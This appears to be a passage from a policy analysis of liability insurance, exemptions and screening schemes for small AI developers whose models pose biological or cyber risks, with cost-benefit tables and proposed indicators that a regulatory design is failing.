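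Private insurance would suit small labs badly even if an insurer were willing to sell it. Suppose a lab has a 1-in-100,000 chance each year of causing losses that exhaust a $500 million policy. The expected payout is only $5,000 a year, but the insurer would need something like the $50,000 hazard assessment to estimate that risk. Most of the first premium would therefore pay for the assessment, the same fixed cost that led legislators to consider an exemption. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) expects premiums to be high but affordable for the major AI developers, which doesn't mean a ten-person lab could afford them. The government could reduce the cost by giving insurers summary results from its own classified tests, as *Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests, though that proposal concerns tests of frontier models.

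Making insurance compulsory would help somewhat. It stops the safest developers from opting out and leaving insurers with only the riskiest. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) argues that this keeps premiums down and makes it easier for new companies to enter the market. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, goes further by proposing that the government insure all AI developers, for a fee based on each one's risk. Experts, including the insured developers, would estimate the risks in surveys designed to reward honest answers. But a dangerous startup would be as unable to afford an accurate fee as an accurate levy.

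The university reactor scheme avoids that problem by making the public bear most of the cost, but this also weakens the university's reason to be careful, since it would pay only $250,000 after a $400 million accident. Critics of Price-Anderson as a whole call its liability limits an unjustified subsidy for nuclear power, while supporters reply that victims are assured of payment and get it sooner than through ordinary lawsuits (Congressional Research Service (2018)). In a $100 billion epidemic, $500 million would cover only 0.5% of the damage. A public backstop for AI labs could therefore compensate victims of moderate accidents, but it could reduce the danger only if the government required labs to meet safety conditions in order to be covered.

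### Four designs for 1,000 developers

Suppose there are 1,000 small developers, 20 of them dangerous, and that full safety duties cost each covered developer $200,000 a year. Covering a dangerous developer avoids $2 million of expected harm a year. On the earlier break-even assumptions, this corresponds to a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of a $100 billion catastrophe, which the duties cut by a fifth. A drafter could choose among four designs, one of which is only an ideal:

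| Design | Yearly cost | Harm avoided | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full duties for everyone | $200 million | $40 million | −$160 million |
| Exempt everyone | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Perfect targeting of the 20 | $4 million | $40 million | $36 million |
| $5,000 screen for everyone, full duties for those it flags | $18.2 million | $32 million | $13.8 million |

The screen finds 16 of the 20 dangerous developers and wrongly flags 50 harmless ones. Screening everyone costs $5 million, and full duties for the 66 flagged developers cost $13.2 million. Nobody can target perfectly, which leaves three options, and on these guesses the screen is the best of them.

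The next table changes one guess at a time. When the number of dangerous developers changes, the screen still finds 80% of them.

| Guess | Starting value | Exempting everyone is best if | Full duties for everyone are best if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm avoided per dangerous developer | $2 million | Below $1.14 million | Above about $45 million |
| Dangerous developers | 20 | 10 or fewer | More than about 330 |
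| Dangerous developers found | 16 | 8 or fewer | Never |
| Harmless developers flagged | 50 | 120 or more | Never |
| Cost of the screen | $5,000 | Above $18,800 | Never |
| Cost of full duties | $200,000 | Above about $409,000 | Below about $13,900 |

The number of dangerous developers is the most worrying guess, because a small error in it could change the answer. RAND's Red ratings suggest about 11 or 12 in every 1,000, and at that rate the screen is barely worth having. That figure is very rough, and it counts tools rather than developers, who can each build several.

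Guesses about harm vary even more. If a drafter puts the yearly chance of catastrophe from a dangerous developer at 1 in 20,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the harm avoided falls to $1 million, and exempting everyone becomes the best choice. Imposing full duties on everyone is best only if that chance is above about 1 in 440.

DNA screening changes this calculation for biological models. If it prevented half the harm by itself, covering a dangerous lab would avoid only $1 million more in harm, and the $5,000 screen would no longer be worth its cost. A legislature that expects strong DNA screening can justify a lighter rule for biological models, but DNA screening is no reason to relax the rule for cyber models.

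The wrongly flagged developers account for $10 million of the screen's $18.2 million cost, twice as much as the screening itself. A second test of the flagged developers is therefore worth paying for. At $20,000 for each of the 66, it would cost $1.3 million, and it would save $8 million if it cleared 40 of the 50 harmless ones. It would still be worthwhile if it also wrongly cleared three of the 16 dangerous ones.

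The table leaves out the value of abandoned research. If the full duties led three harmless labs to withhold models that are each worth $5 million a year to other scientists, society would lose more than the screen's net benefit. Having the state pay for the duties would prevent much of this loss.

### Signs that a design is failing

The absence of a catastrophe is almost no evidence that a design works. If 20 developers each had a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of causing one, a country that exempted them all would see a catastrophe about once in 500 years. Drafters need evidence that arrives sooner, and they should specify in the law who will collect it. Evans, Lim and Jeffery (2026), in *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026 is a Major Step*, complain that US governments have rarely evaluated the biosecurity rules they introduced after the anthrax letters, and that some of those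 rules wouldn't have prevented the incidents that prompted them.

DNA screening offers an example of measurable targets. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) want more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. They also want genetic material to stay cheap and easy to buy for legitimate customers, so a scheme that catches every attacker but delays ordinary science would not meet their goals.

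A regulator could test a screen for AI developers by submitting disguised applications based on models that experts already consider dangerous. In the example, the screen should flag about 24 of 30 such applications. If it flags 12 or fewer, exempting everyone would probably be better, though 30 cases give only a rough estimate.

Random audits of developers that passed the screen are much less informative. Four dangerous developers would remain among the 934 that the screen did not flag, and auditing 50 of the 934 would have only about a 20% chance of finding even one. If the screen were useless and had missed all 20 dangerous developers, 50 audits would still find none of them about a third of the time. Finding none is therefore weak evidence that the screen works, though finding even one would be a serious warning.

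Other failures show up in ordinary records:

- Registration is failing if many newly published models have no entry in the register.
- Self-assessment is failing if scores cluster just below the level that brings a review.
- A screen is too broad if more than about 120 harmless developers a year end up with full duties, or if flagged labs often abandon projects that assessors later judge safe.
- A full exemption is failing if independent reviewers, such as those at RAND's planned observatory, keep finding high-risk models from exempt developers.
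- Full coverage is failing if small labs publish fewer models than similar labs abroad and the assessments of their models almost never find anything.

These checks need a fixed date and someone with the power to change the rule. The November policy on DNA screening calls for a review at least every four years, and the Senate bill would require the Commerce Department to update its rules at least every two. Even two years may be too long for AI models, so the regulator should be able to change the questions on a form or the cut-off for a review without waiting for new legislation.
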